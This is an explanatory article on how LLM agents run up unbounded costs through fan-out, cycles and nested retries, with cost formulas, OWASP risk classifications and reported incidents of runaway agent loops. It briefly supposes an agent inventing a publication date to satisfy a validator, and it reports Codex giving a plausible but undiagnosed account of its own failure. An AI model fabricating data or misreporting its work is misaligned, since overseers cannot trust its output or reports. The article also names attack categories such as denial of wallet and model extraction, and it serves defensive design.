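# Unbounded resource consumption in LLM agents: fan-out, cycles and how to bound them before deployment

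## What agents consume and how a run becomes unbounded

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the next step towards a goal. The agent calls the model, acts on the reply and calls the model again. The replies determine how long this continues, whereas in a conventional application the programmer decides in advance how often the program calls a model. The same request can take an agent five model calls one time and several hundred the next, and the operator pays for all of them. An application's lack of adequate control over the resources it uses is usually called unbounded consumption, a term from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. In agents, unbounded consumption has two structural sources: steps that start several other steps at once, and paths that lead back to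 where they began.

### The agent loop and its costs

The program sends the model a prompt with instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, such as a web search or a database query. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to call one or more tools. The program runs those tools, appends their results to the context (the text the model receives as input) and calls the model again. It repeats this until a reply contains no tool request. A turn is one model call by an agent, together with the tool calls it requests and their results. An agent run is everything the system executes for one request, including all sub-agents (agents that another agent starts), tool calls and retries.

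Models read and write text in tokens, units of a few characters each, and commercial providers generally charge by the token, at separate rates for input and output. A model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the program resends the whole context at every turn. By the tenth turn, the operator has paid ten times for the original instructions and nine times for the result of the first tool call. Total input therefore grows faster than the number of turns, although many providers charge less for input they have recently processed. Tools carry their own charges, such as a fee per search. When the operator hosts the model, each run uses the operator's own processor time and memory, and an excessive run may slow the service before it raises the bill.

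How predictable a system's resource use is depends on whether a programmer or the LLM chooses the next step. If a programmer writes a workflow that always summarises a document, translates the summary and checks the translation, anyone reading the code can see that each document takes three model calls. In an agent, the LLM decides the application's control flow. *Agentic AI* (2025), OWASP's catalogue of threats to agent systems, treats this property as fundamental to an agent's autonomy. It describes a range of designs, from hardcoded orchestration, through agents constrained by code or a finite-state machine, to agents whose decisions depend purely on interactions and model reasoning. A state machine restricts which steps can follow which, but it doesn't limit how many times the system can repeat a loop unless it also counts the steps.

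### Fan-out, cycles and a research assistant

A run can grow at several points in a research assistant made up of a planner agent, searcher agents, a search tool and a reviewer agent. The planner splits the user's question into sub-questions and starts one searcher for each, all in parallel. Each searcher runs its own loop, querying the search tool and reading the results until it has enough information. The reviewer then reads the combined findings and either accepts them as the answer or returns them with objections to the planner, which starts a new set of searchers.

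The assistant's design is not unusual. It combines three patterns that OWASP lists as emerging building blocks: planning agents, which devise and execute multi-step plans; coordinating agents, which assign subtasks to specialists; and reflective agents, which repeatedly evaluate and critique their own output. In the assistant, a separate agent does the critique.

An execution graph shows this structure, with nodes for model calls, tools, agents or routers (components that choose between paths) and edges for what can run next. In the assistant's graph, the planner has an edge to the searchers, each searcher has edges to and from the search tool, and the searchers have an edge to the reviewer. The reviewer has one edge to the finished answer and one back to the planner.

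Fan-out means that one step starts several others, and its width is how many it starts. If the planner starts four searchers, the width is four. A searcher can also fan out, when its model requests several searches in a single turn. Depth is the number of levels of agents or tasks started by other agents or tasks. The assistant has one such level below the planner. If a developer gave the searchers a tool for starting more searchers, the depth would depend on the models' replies at run time.

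A cycle is a path in the execution graph that returns to a node already visited. The assistant has a small cycle between each searcher and its search tool, and a large one from the planner through the searchers and the reviewer back to the planner. The client library for a search service may add another by retrying failed requests automatically, and this cycle would not appear in the agent's own code.

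| Place in the workflow | What can grow | What sets the amount, if no code limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner starts searchers | Width | The number of sub-questions in the planner's reply |
| Searcher requests searches | Width within one turn | The number of tool requests in the searcher's reply |
| Searcher returns to the search tool | Number of turns | The searcher's model, when it stops asking for searches |
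| Reviewer returns work to the planner | Passes through the whole workflow | The reviewer's verdict |
| Client library repeats a failed search | Tool calls per search | The library's settings and the service's responses |

The small cycle runs inside the large one, so modest increases in each multiply. Suppose the planner starts four searchers, each searcher takes five turns, and the planner and reviewer take one model call each. One pass then takes 22 model calls, and a single rejection doubles that to 44. If every searcher also needs two more turns on each pass, the run takes 60 calls to answer one question, even though no component has malfunctioned.

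Wide fan-outs and cycles call for different precautions. Costs build up gradually in a cycle, which gives a monitor time to intervene, whereas a wide fan-out commits the money almost at once. By the time a dashboard shows forty searchers, all forty are already running. If a searcher can start other searchers, both problems occur together, because the execution graph then contains a cycle with a fan-out inside it and the number of agents multiplies with each new level.

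### Bounded runs and runs that merely tend to stop

A run can produce a large bill and still be bounded. Suppose the assistant's code limits each plan to 20 searchers, ends each searcher after 15 turns and lets the reviewer return the work at most twice. One pass then takes at most 302 model calls: one for the planner, 300 for the searchers and one for the reviewer. Three passes take at most 906. This is a worst-case bound, a number that no run can exceed, provided that no underlying library automatically retries failed model calls. A team that expected 22 calls may find 906 far too many, but it can calculate the figure before deployment and lower it by changing the three limits. To bound spending, the team also needs a maximum number of tokens per call and a maximum charge for tools.

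Without those three constants, the run ends when the searchers' models stop requesting searches and the reviewer's model accepts the findings. This usually happens, so a developer can run a hundred tests, see them all finish and conclude that the workflow terminates, when it has only tended to stop on the inputs they tried. An instruction in the prompt to use no more than five searches does not guarantee that the run will end either. The model will probably follow the instruction, but if it requests a sixth search, the program will run it. An effective bound must stop a repeated path whatever the model or a tool returns, which a counter in the code around the loop can do.

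Average behaviour is a poor substitute for such a limit, because successive rejections are unlikely to be independent. When the search index holds no good answer to a question, the second set of searchers will find as little as the first, and the reviewer will reject the work for the same reason. If the reviewer rejects one piece of work in ten, three rejections in a row will therefore probably occur more often than the once in a thousand runs that independence would imply. These long runs are concentrated in particular kinds of request, and a test set may contain none of them.

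In some loops, code alone decides whether to continue, so no model can choose to stop. Suppose the search client retries each failed request until one succeeds, and the operator's subscription to the search service has lapsed. Every request fails, so the searcher's model never receives a result and never gets a turn in which it could give up. Or suppose a rule in the code returns any report with fewer than three independent sources to the planner, and the user asks about a subject with only two. The report goes back whatever the reviewer decides, and each lap runs a complete new set of searchers. Ordinary software can loop forever in the same way, but each lap is much more expensive in an agent.

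Eventually something outside the workflow ends these runs, such as the account running out of credit, a server restarting, or an engineer noticing. The context window, the maximum input that a model accepts, can also stop a loop, because an agent that keeps appending results will eventually exceed it and fail, but designers should not rely on this. The turns just before the failure are the most expensive, since each one carries a nearly full context, and many agent programs summarise or cut the history so that the loop can continue. The window also doesn't limit the cycle through the reviewer if the planner gives each new set of searchers a fresh context. A provider's rate limit won't end the run either if the agent's code responds by waiting and trying again.

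### How OWASP classifies the problem

OWASP's list of the ten most critical risks to LLM applications once included Model Denial of Service, which covered attacks that overload a model until legitimate users cannot reach it. The 2025 edition replaced that entry with Unbounded Consumption. Sauter's *Beyond DoS* attributes the change to the wider range of harms being considered, including financial loss and model theft. One addition was denial of wallet, an attack that runs up the victim's metered charges, possibly without interrupting the service. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* gives a simple example, a prompt that asks for a minimum number of tokens in the response.

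OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes the weakness as occurring when an application "allows users to conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one use of a model to produce output. That wording fits a chatbot flooded with messages better than it fits the research assistant, whose user sends one request while the software conducts all the other inferences. None of the entry's seven examples of vulnerability mentions an agent loop or a sub-agent. Four concern what arrives from outside: floods of inputs of varying length, high volumes of operations that exploit pay-per-use pricing, continuous inputs larger than the context window, and unusually demanding queries.

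The recommended countermeasures have a similar emphasis. A rate limit on requests from a single source will admit the one request that sets off a runaway agent. Timeouts are more relevant, as is OWASP's advice to keep any single user or request from consuming excessive resources. The most relevant countermeasure is a limit on the number of queued actions and total actions. A cap on total actions could effectively bound an agent run, but only if it applied to each run, and OWASP does not specify whether it should apply to a run, a user or the whole system.

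The other three examples have nothing to do with execution structure, so someone who has to bound a workflow can set them aside. In model extraction, an attacker collects enough of a model's outputs to build a partial copy. Functional replication uses the target's outputs as synthetic training data for another model, and side-channel attacks exploit input filtering to obtain a model's weights or details of its architecture. OWASP groups these with denial of service because, it says, they all depend on a common class of vulnerability. But an attacker could copy a model through many thousands of single calls, each short and strictly bounded, and limits on width or repetition within a run would not prevent this. Countermeasures against model theft, such as watermarking outputs and restricting the token probabilities an application discloses, would not help bound the research assistant's runs.

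OWASP's *Agentic AI* (version 1.1, December 2025) focuses on agents. Its fourth threat, Resource Overload (T4), occurs when attackers deliberately exhaust an agent's computational power, memory or external services. OWASP relates T4 to Unbounded Consumption but treats agents separately because they can trigger their own tasks, spawn additional processes and coordinate with other agents, "leading to exponential resource consumption".

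Four scenarios illustrate the threat. In the first, an attacker feeds a security system inputs that require heavy analysis, so it detects real threats too late. In the second, an attacker triggers complex decision-making in many agents at once, which degrades the whole system. In the third, an attacker sends an agent requests that lead to excessive calls to an external service, which exhausts the quota and leaves the operator with a high bill. In the fourth, several memory-intensive tasks cause fragmentation and leaks that also bring down dependent services. The second scenario is the closest to fan-out, but none of the four involves an agent starting agents that start others.

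That omission matters because the exponential claim depends on it. OWASP offers no derivation or measurement, and the claim is true only of some structures. Consumption grows exponentially with depth when each agent starts more than one agent at the next level. With a width of three, for example, there are three agents at the first level, nine at the second and 27 at the third. Two agents that hand a task back and forth add the same number of model calls with each exchange, but they can do so forever, so a system without exponential growth isn't necessarily safe. In the research assistant, calls rise in proportion to the number of searchers, their turns and the number of passes, as long as no searcher can start another.

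Most of OWASP's material on repetition is also outside T4. The "Reflection Loop Trap", in which an attacker triggers infinite or excessively deep self-analysis, is listed under the manipulation of an agent's goals. A scenario in which attackers saturate agents with continuous high-priority tasks is listed under human attacks on multi-agent systems, and one in which agents flood a system with task requests under rogue agents. This arrangement suits a security team tracing how an attacker gets in, but it is less convenient for a designer, because the same missing limit may allow all three. T4's countermeasures include quotas and rate limits per agent session, and adaptive scaling, which adds capacity as load rises. Scaling may keep a service available during an attack, but it increases the bill if the operator pays for capacity by use.

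The next edition of the general list, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August 2026, brought agents into the Unbounded Consumption entry itself. An SC Media article produced in partnership with the project behind the list ranks unbounded consumption sixth. It had been tenth, and its rise of four places is the largest on the list. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, explaining to ReversingLabs why the neighbouring risk of excessive agency had also risen, said that simple chat interfaces and single-step tools had given way to agents that have persistent memory, use tools and carry out multi-step tasks.

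The new rank, sixth, is only limited evidence that runaway consumption has become more common, because it reflects professional judgement more than incident counts. For this edition, OWASP (2026) tested expert opinion against thousands of recorded incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the 7,714 incidents came from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify, and the data carried a quarter of the weight, with a practitioner vote carrying the rest. Vulnerability databases are also unlikely to include cases where a company's own agent ran all weekend because of a badly written loop.

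Invicti describes a shift in the entry's content from denial of service to cost asymmetry, and quotes OWASP's statement that attackers can trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". The cost of a single crafted input rises with reasoning models, which generate long intermediate text before they answer, and with chains of tools called through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between agents and tools. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security firm's summary of the new edition, describes fan-out, in which agent architectures can turn one request into multiple downstream operations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* attributes unbounded consumption to a lack of adequate controls over how the LLM uses resources, a description that fits the research assistant whether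 or not anyone is attacking it. The category still includes model cloning.

Both Invicti and Citadelo report that the new entry no longer treats limiting the number of requests as sufficient. The entry calls for token-based cost controls, spending caps and agent-level circuit breakers, which stop a run when its behaviour crosses a set threshold. In Citadelo's version, the circuit breakers limit recursion depth and loops, and the firm's own checklist adds fan-out.

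## Estimating how cost grows with turns, branches and retries

Counting model calls understates the cost of a long run, because late calls in an agent's loop process far more text than early ones. Simple formulas describe how consumption grows when one agent takes more turns, when agents start other agents, when several layers of software retry the same failed call, and when a cycle contains a fan-out. Designers can't use these formulas to predict an individual bill, but can use them to decide which quantity to limit first, since doubling the number of passes through a workflow may only double the cost, while doubling the depth can multiply it more than a hundredfold.

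### Each turn pays for the turns before it

Let c be the number of tokens that the instructions, tool descriptions and user's request take up in every prompt. Let g be the number that each turn adds to the context, counting both the model's reply and the tool results. The model reads c tokens on the first turn, c + g on the second and c + (n − 1)g on turn n, for a total of n·c + g·n(n − 1)/2 input tokens over n turns. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) counts tokens the same way in its drone-control experiments, adding up the instructions, request, history and tool output in each prompt and then summing over the run.

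With c = 2,000 and g = 1,500, ten turns use 20,000 + 67,500 = 87,500 input tokens, and a hundred turns use 200,000 + 7,425,000 = 7,625,000, about 87 times as many. By the fourth turn, accumulated history already makes up more of the total than the fixed text does.

This growth is quadratic, so doubling the number of turns in a long run means reading about four times as many tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) loosely attributes the high cost of coding agents to "exponential growth of input tokens". The agents in that study carry the whole history forward unchanged, which produces quadratic growth if each turn adds a similar amount. Exponential growth would double the total every fixed number of turns, whereas the 100-turn run above needs another 42 turns to double its total, and each later doubling takes longer.

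In real runs, turns add very different numbers of tokens to the context, and the tokens added earliest are reread the most times. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of the formula that doesn't assume a constant g. It divides a run into segments and shows that every call in one segment rereads the tokens added in the segment before. If a searcher fetches a 20,000-token web page on turn 5 of a 50-turn run, the remaining 45 turns reread it, which adds 900,000 input tokens. If it fetches the same page on turn 45, rereading adds only 100,000. Limiting the length of tool results may therefore save more tokens than shortening the instructions.

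In an example from OWASP's 2026 list, quoted by SC Media, the cost of a turn climbs from roughly $0.001 at the start of a session to about $0.50 by turn 100. No single request is large enough to trigger a rate limit, but many such sessions together cost hundreds of dollars. If the cost per turn rises evenly, a 100-turn session costs about $25, and ten sessions cost about $250.

OWASP's figures are illustrative, not measured, and they imply a fairly extreme agent. For the cost of a turn to rise 500-fold by turn 100 at a constant price per token, each turn has to add about five times as many tokens as the first prompt contained. In the example with c = 2,000 and g = 1,500, the agent reads only 75 times as many tokens on turn 100 as on turn 1. An agent with short instructions and tools that return long documents could come close to OWASP's ratio.

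### What caching, trimming and summarising change

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, prices started at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 100-turn run costs $76.25 for input. If the model writes 300 of the 1,500 tokens that each turn adds, output costs another $1.50, for a total of $77.75. The ten-turn run costs $1.03. Output tokens are five times as expensive as input tokens but make up only 2% of the longer run's bill.

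Prompt caching reduces this cost considerably. The provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text, as each prompt in an agent's loop normally does. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists $12.50 per million tokens for writing to the cache and $1 for reading from it. The 100-turn run writes 150,500 tokens to the cache for about $1.90 and reads 7,474,500 from it for about $7.50. With output, the run costs about $10.90, a seventh of the uncached price.

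Caching changes the price per token but not how cost grows with turns. The agent still rereads its history at every turn, so the cost of reading still rises with the square of the number of turns. With a tenfold discount, rereading in a run about 3.2 times as long costs as much as it would in the original run without caching. In this example, rereading costs more than a turn's new input and output combined from turn 24 onwards. In real runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on coding tasks, Bai and colleagues also found that cache reads accounted for more tokens and dollars than any other category in every phase of the work.

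Some discounts are larger. Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price for a cache read on most of its models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. Even at a fortieth, a run can have only about six times as many turns before rereading costs as much as it did for the original number of turns at full price.

The discount also depends on timing. Anthropic offers caches that last five minutes or an hour, with writes at 1.25 times or twice the input price, respectively. If a slow tool or a wait for human approval outlasts the cache, the next turn must write the whole context again. At the Claude Opus 5 prices in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, a context of 150,500 tokens costs about $0.08 to read from the cache and $0.94 to write again with the five-minute option. An estimate that assumes every read will hit the cache will therefore be too low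 for runs with such delays.

A long context can raise the price per token. OpenAI doubles Astra's input and cache rates for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, a threshold the example would reach at turn 182. Switching to a cheaper model, like caching, lowers the cost without changing how fast it grows with the number of turns. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol at a fifth of Astra's rates for input, cached input and output, which would bring the uncached 100-turn run down to $15.55.

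Prices also change at short notice, so it is safer to estimate in tokens, then convert to money and record the date of the price used. Anthropic announced that Claude Sonnet 5 would rise from $2 and $10 per million input and output tokens to $3 and $15 on 1 September 2026, then cancelled the increase. A budget drawn up in August using the announced prices would have been 50% too high.

Trimming the context can make token use grow linearly with the number of turns. If the program never sends more than W tokens per turn, n turns read at most n·W tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens per turn, the 100-turn run reads 2,885,000 tokens instead of 7,625,000.

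Trimming the history doesn't necessarily make a run cheaper, because it can defeat caching. Suppose the program discards the oldest part of the history at every turn once the context is full. The cache applies only up to the first point where the new prompt differs from the stored one, so the program pays the full input price for everything after the fixed instructions. The trimmed run uses 62% fewer tokens, but at Astra's prices its input costs about $25, compared with about $9 for the untrimmed run with caching.

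Summarising at intervals avoids most of this. If the program replaces the history with a 2,000-token summary every 20 turns, the model reads about 1.9 million tokens over the 100 turns, including the calls that write the summaries. The cache stays valid between summaries, so the input costs about $4. Growth is linear as long as the summaries stay the same length. If the program appends each new summary to the old ones, growth is quadratic again, but slower.

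All these figures assume that the agent takes the same number of turns with a shorter history, and it may not. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which removing 38.4% of tool-output tokens raised the billed cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again. One experiment isn't enough to tell whether trimming generally saves money, but it shows that a designer has to measure the bill as well as the tokens removed.

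Token totals can hide differences in cost. *FlowPlan* (2026), which compares ways of making coding agents cheaper, adds uncached input, cache writes, cache reads and output into one figure. This total rightly includes any auxiliary calls a method makes, but it counts a token read from cache the same as an output token, which costs 50 times as much on Astra.

### Agents that start agents

If every agent starts b others, down to a depth of d, the run contains 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ agents. With b = 5 and d = 3, that is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156. The lowest level accounts for 125 of them, or 80%, so most of the money is spent on the agents furthest from the original request.

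Depth affects the number of agents more than width does because depth is the exponent. Raising the width from 5 to 6 increases the total from 156 to 259, while keeping the width at 5 and adding a fourth level increases it to 781. If each of the 156 agents takes ten turns with the same c and g as before, they read a total of 13.65 million input tokens and cost about $160 at Astra's uncached prices.

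Splitting work among agents can reduce the number of tokens read, because each new agent starts with a short context and doesn't reread what the others have found. One agent that takes 100 turns reads 7,625,000 tokens, whereas ten agents that take ten turns each read 875,000 in total. The real saving is smaller, because each agent needs a briefing, the agent that started it has to read its report, and two agents may do the same work. A fan-out of fixed width and depth can still be a sensible way to shorten a long loop, but it becomes dangerous when the models decide the depth.

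### Retries inside retries

Layers of software often retry failures independently. In the research assistant, the search service's client library, the tool function that wraps it, and the framework that runs the tool might each make up to four attempts. If the service is down, each attempt by the framework triggers up to four by the tool function, and each of those triggers up to four by the library, so one search can produce up to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to the service. In general, the maximum is the product of the attempts allowed at each layer. It is easy to underestimate because many libraries have a setting for the number of retries, and three retries mean four attempts.

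This problem is hard to see in normal operation. If one request in ten fails at random, the library's second attempt usually succeeds, so the outer layers rarely retry and the average search takes about 1.11 requests. During an outage, every attempt fails and each search takes 64 requests. A test against a healthy service would therefore measure an overhead of 11%, far below the 6,300% reached in an outage. Longer waits between attempts spread the requests out but don't reduce their number. Allowing only one layer to retry reduces the maximum to four requests per search.

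The cost of a retry depends on what the layer repeats. Model providers generally don't charge for requests they reject because of overload. But if the code calls the model again because a reply failed a format check, the operator pays for every reply. Restarting a whole searcher repeats all its turns. If the searcher's model repeats a failed search itself, each error message is added to the context and makes every later turn more expensive.

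### Passes and levels

When a cycle contains a fan-out, the number of workers grows linearly if only the planner starts workers, but exponentially if each worker starts more. If the reviewer returns the work until the planner has made four passes, each with five workers, the run uses 20 workers. Ten passes would use 50. If every worker instead starts five more, four levels contain 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 workers, and ten levels contain more than 12 million.

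The difference is how many agents can start the next round. The reviewer combines five reports into a single verdict, so only one planner starts the next pass. Every pass therefore has five workers, and the total number of worker runs grows linearly. When workers start workers, nothing merges the branches, so each round is five times as large as the last and the total grows exponentially. A designer can tell which case applies by checking whether every path from a worker back to a fan-out goes through a step that waits for all the workers and then continues only once. If the reviewer ran separately on each report, and each rejection started its own planner, the research assistant's cycle would also grow exponentially.

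Workers that can start others won't always do so, so the total depends on how many each one starts on average. Suppose each worker starts m others on average, independently of the rest. If m is below 1, five initial workers lead to an average total of 5/(1 − m), which is 10 workers when m is 0.5 and 50 when it is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the average total is infinite. A new model or a revised prompt that raises m from 0.9 to 1.1 could therefore turn a workflow that has always finished into one that may never finish.

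| What grows | Formula | Example | Effect of one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns of one agent | n·c + g·n(n − 1)/2 input tokens | 100 turns read 7,625,000 tokens | Turn 101 reads 152,000 tokens |
| Levels of agents | 1 + b + … + bᵈ agents | Width 5 and depth 3 give 156 agents | A fourth level adds 625 agents |
| Layers that retry | Product of the attempts at each layer | Four attempts at three layers give 64 calls | A fourth layer adds 192 calls |
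| Passes through a reviewer | Passes × width | Four passes of five give 20 workers | A fifth pass adds five workers |
| Levels of workers that start workers | b + b² + … + bᵈ workers | Four levels of five give 780 workers | A fifth level adds 3,125 workers |

The worst-case estimate for the research assistant must combine these effects, which can interact. For example, if the planner keeps the reports from every earlier pass, the total number of workers grows linearly with the number of passes, but the planner's total input grows quadratically.

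### How much ordinary runs vary

Designers usually take the values of n and g in these formulas from test runs, which vary a good deal even when nothing goes wrong. Bai and colleagues ran a coding agent with eight models on 500 real software problems, four times for each model and problem. The highest token count among the four runs was on average about twice the lowest, and in the most extreme cases it was 30 times the lowest.

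The twofold figure is useful for forecasting a monthly bill, but the 30-fold figure shows why it is risky to set a limit from a handful of tests. Quadratic growth helps explain the larger figure. If each turn adds a similar number of tokens and the accumulated history accounts for most of the total, a run needs only about five and a half times as many turns to use 30 times as many tokens.

This variation persists in newer models. Ouyang and colleagues collected 11,712 runs on 240 tasks with six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and report that consumption on the same task can vary more than tenfold. Their tasks included answering questions by searching for information, which is closer to the research assistant's work than software repair is.

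Extra tokens often don't improve results. In the coding runs, accuracy peaked at intermediate cost, and the expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Most models also used more tokens on problems that none of them could solve than on problems that all of them could. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop.

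A designer can't easily predict which requests will be expensive. Human ratings of difficulty correlated only modestly with token use. Of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour. Cost also depends on the harness, the program that runs the agent's loop. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* cites a comparison in which the cost of completing the same feature with the same model varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses. Measurements from one harness may therefore be a poor guide to costs in another.

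Asking an agent to estimate its own token use doesn't help much. Bai and colleagues had models inspect each problem and predict how many tokens they would use. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens.

Purpose-built predictors do somewhat better, mainly once a run is under way. For GPT-5.4 on coding tasks, Ouyang and colleagues compared their trained predictor with always guessing the median of past runs. Before the run started, the predictor's average error was 144,000 tokens, compared with 179,000 for the median. When it could use completed calls to predict the remaining tokens, its average error was 80,000, compared with 130,000 for the median. On a set of repeated tasks, the ranges predicted before the start were meant to contain 90% of outcomes but contained 82%.

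## Recognising runaway runs that nobody intended

A high bill doesn't by itself show that a run went wrong, given the 30-fold differences that Bai and colleagues found between attempts at the same problem. A runaway run keeps consuming resources after further turns have stopped bringing it closer to a result, without anyone having chosen this. Evidence about such runs comes mainly from bug reports and from people who paid the bills. The surveys that try to measure how common they are come from companies that sell cost controls.

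### What the bug reports record

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents between 2023 and 2026 in which LLM agents overran their budgets. Khan, an independent researcher who also wrote a budget-tracking library, searched the bug reports of 21 agent projects on GitHub for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Each project had at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, and either offered a cost or token limit or had a bug report about runaway spending. Of 167 candidates, Khan kept 110 that stated a loss or a multiplication of tokens, described a specific mechanism, or included a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem.

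Only 63 of the 110 entries describe actual incidents. In 28 others, a maintainer acknowledges that the software lacks a working limit. Another 14 are requests for such a limit, and five are borderline.

Khan sorted all 110 entries, not just the incidents, into eight groups by mechanism. Retry loops form the largest group, with 27 entries, followed by problems with seeing what a run costs, with 22. Context amplification, in which a loop or an optimiser keeps enlarging the prompt, accounts for 13 entries, as does storage amplification. Missing budget controls account for 12 and delegation to several sub-agents for 11. Six entries cover settings that the software silently drops before they reach the model provider, and the remaining six cover images that inflate the prompt. In one LangChain report, a single image encoded as text took up about 254,000 input tokens.

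These counts are rough. A second rater sorted the entries independently, and the two raters agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.44, where 1 is perfect). Many incidents fit more than one group. For example, if the software ignores a setting that should disable retries, the result is both a retry loop and a dropped setting. The raters agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.837, on whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request. That agreement doesn't validate the figure of 63, because Khan got it from a separate editorial grouping. Under the labels that the second rater checked, 82 of the 110 entries are bugs.

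The recorded losses are modest. The largest, about $2,150 from a single user, dominates the catalogue's total. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because of a loop in compaction, the step that summarises a conversation when it nears the context limit. A second report of the same fault refers to at least ten more. Some loops cost almost nothing at first. Khan reproduced a real failure in the LangGraph framework that cost $0.0054 over eight calls.

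Khan selected projects partly because their users had reported overruns, so the catalogue shows that the problem recurs in independently built software but not how common it is. It also omits closed products such as Cursor and Replit Agent, small projects, and reports in languages other than English. A company that loses a large sum has little reason to describe the loss in a public bug report, so the worst losses may be missing. Khan found no case in which anything stopped an overrun before a user had paid, but people seldom file bug reports about overruns that a limit prevented.

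To check the catalogue, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without first filtering for cost problems, and read 186 of their 3,461 bug reports. Twelve projects had qualifying reports, 63 in total, which matches the earlier count by coincidence. This suggests that the catalogue isn't merely a product of its search terms. But only one person classified these reports, and the share of projects with a qualifying report is not a failure rate. The rise from 25 catalogue entries in 2024 to 52 in 2025 also doesn't show that agents became more prone to overruns, because the number of agent projects grew too.

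### Failed calls and rejected output

The simplest accident begins when a tool returns an error and the model repeats the call because the task still needs the result. Repeating the call makes sense if the service is briefly unavailable, but not if a record is corrupt or the agent lacks permission. A message such as "request failed" gives the model no way to tell these situations apart. The retry loops that Khan reconstructed from the catalogue also include cases where agents keep asking for clarification or invent arguments for a tool.

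An agent that keeps retrying a failed call leaves consecutive turns in the log with the same tool name, arguments and error, while the input tokens rise by a similar amount each time. A search for exact duplicates will miss some cases, because the model may reword a query or the program may add a new timestamp to each call. Comparing the errors as well as the arguments catches more of them. If a client library retries the call, the agent's log may contain only one slow tool call, and the operator must look for the retries in the service's records or on its invoice.

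Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes an agent that came across a corrupted empty value while reconciling a financial company's ledger. Its formatting tool failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. That is more than four calls a second, probably too fast for a single agent that waits for each reply. According to Churchill, each attempt set off another burst of calls, so the loop may well have contained a fan-out. Churchill relies on Help Net Security's coverage of a Google Cloud and Mandiant report, so the details have been retold twice.

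A validator that never accepts the output can cause a similar loop without any tool failing. A validator is code, or another model, that checks an agent's output and returns it for correction. Suppose the research assistant must give a publication date for every source, and one source has none. The validator rejects the report when the model leaves the field empty, and again when the model writes "unknown". If the model then invents a date, the loop ends with a false answer. Two conflicting rules can have the same effect, for example if the report must quote every source in full and also fit on one page. The model then alternates between a report that is too long and one that is incomplete.

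The log of such a run contains many model calls with few tool calls between them. The same one or two rejection messages repeat, and the drafts are nearly identical or alternate between two versions. Every request to the model provider succeeds, so a dashboard of failed requests won't show the problem.

### Work that agents pass back and forth

Two agents can also keep returning a task to each other. Suppose a writing agent asks a checking agent to confirm a figure. The checker doesn't have the source, so it returns the task and asks for the source. The writer can't search, so it delegates that request to the checker as a new task. If each handover starts with a fresh context, neither agent has a record of the earlier rounds, and each decision is reasonable given the message that prompted it.

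This accident is hard to find in one agent's log, which contains only short tasks that ended normally. It becomes visible when the operator sorts the messages from all the agents in a run by time. The sender and recipient alternate, the content barely changes, and no new document or result appears between handovers.

Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, describes four agents in a market-research pipeline that looped for 11 days in November 2025 and cost $47,000. The pipeline had worked correctly in testing. The bill averaged about $4,300 a day, so a daily spending check could have stopped the loop after about a tenth of the loss. A vendor's blog post is weak evidence for the exact sum, though. Both this figure and the ledger agent's $50,000 are more than 20 times the largest loss in Khan's catalogue, perhaps because the worst accidents happen at companies that don't file public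 bug reports, or because the accounts exaggerate the losses.

### Finished work that the agent continues

Some loops consist entirely of successful steps. If the prompt describes an activity, such as reviewing data and improving an analysis, but doesn't specify a result, the model can always find something else to check before it gives a final answer. Compaction can make this worse because the agent may reread a file if the summary doesn't mention the first reading.

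*AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a review loop from the customer's side. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, had used OpenAI's coding agent Codex for months at little cost. He had never limited how often it could automatically buy $5 of extra credit. About a month before he noticed the charges, a software fault erased all his Codex chats. He reinstalled the program and asked it to revive an ambitious project, and the agent began reviewing the same data over and over. It was running on a Mac Mini that he used remotely, and he didn't check it during two weeks in Europe because his data connection was poor.

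Albergotti discovered the problem from the charges on a Sunday morning in July 2026, after his return. On some days OpenAI had charged him for more than 20 top-ups of $5 each. The charges totalled just under $500. When he asked Codex what had happened, it replied that the agent had taken the project's prompt "too literally", although Codex had written that prompt. He then asked Codex to help him get a refund, and relayed messages between it and OpenAI's customer-support chatbot. He received no refund, and he didn't reach a person at OpenAI until he contacted its press office.

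Codex's explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible account of a failure without diagnosing it. The effect of the automatic top-ups is clearer, since without them the run would have stopped when the credit ran out. They also split the cost into many small charges, each easy to overlook. Albergotti calls the bill entirely avoidable and advises other users to limit their top-ups.

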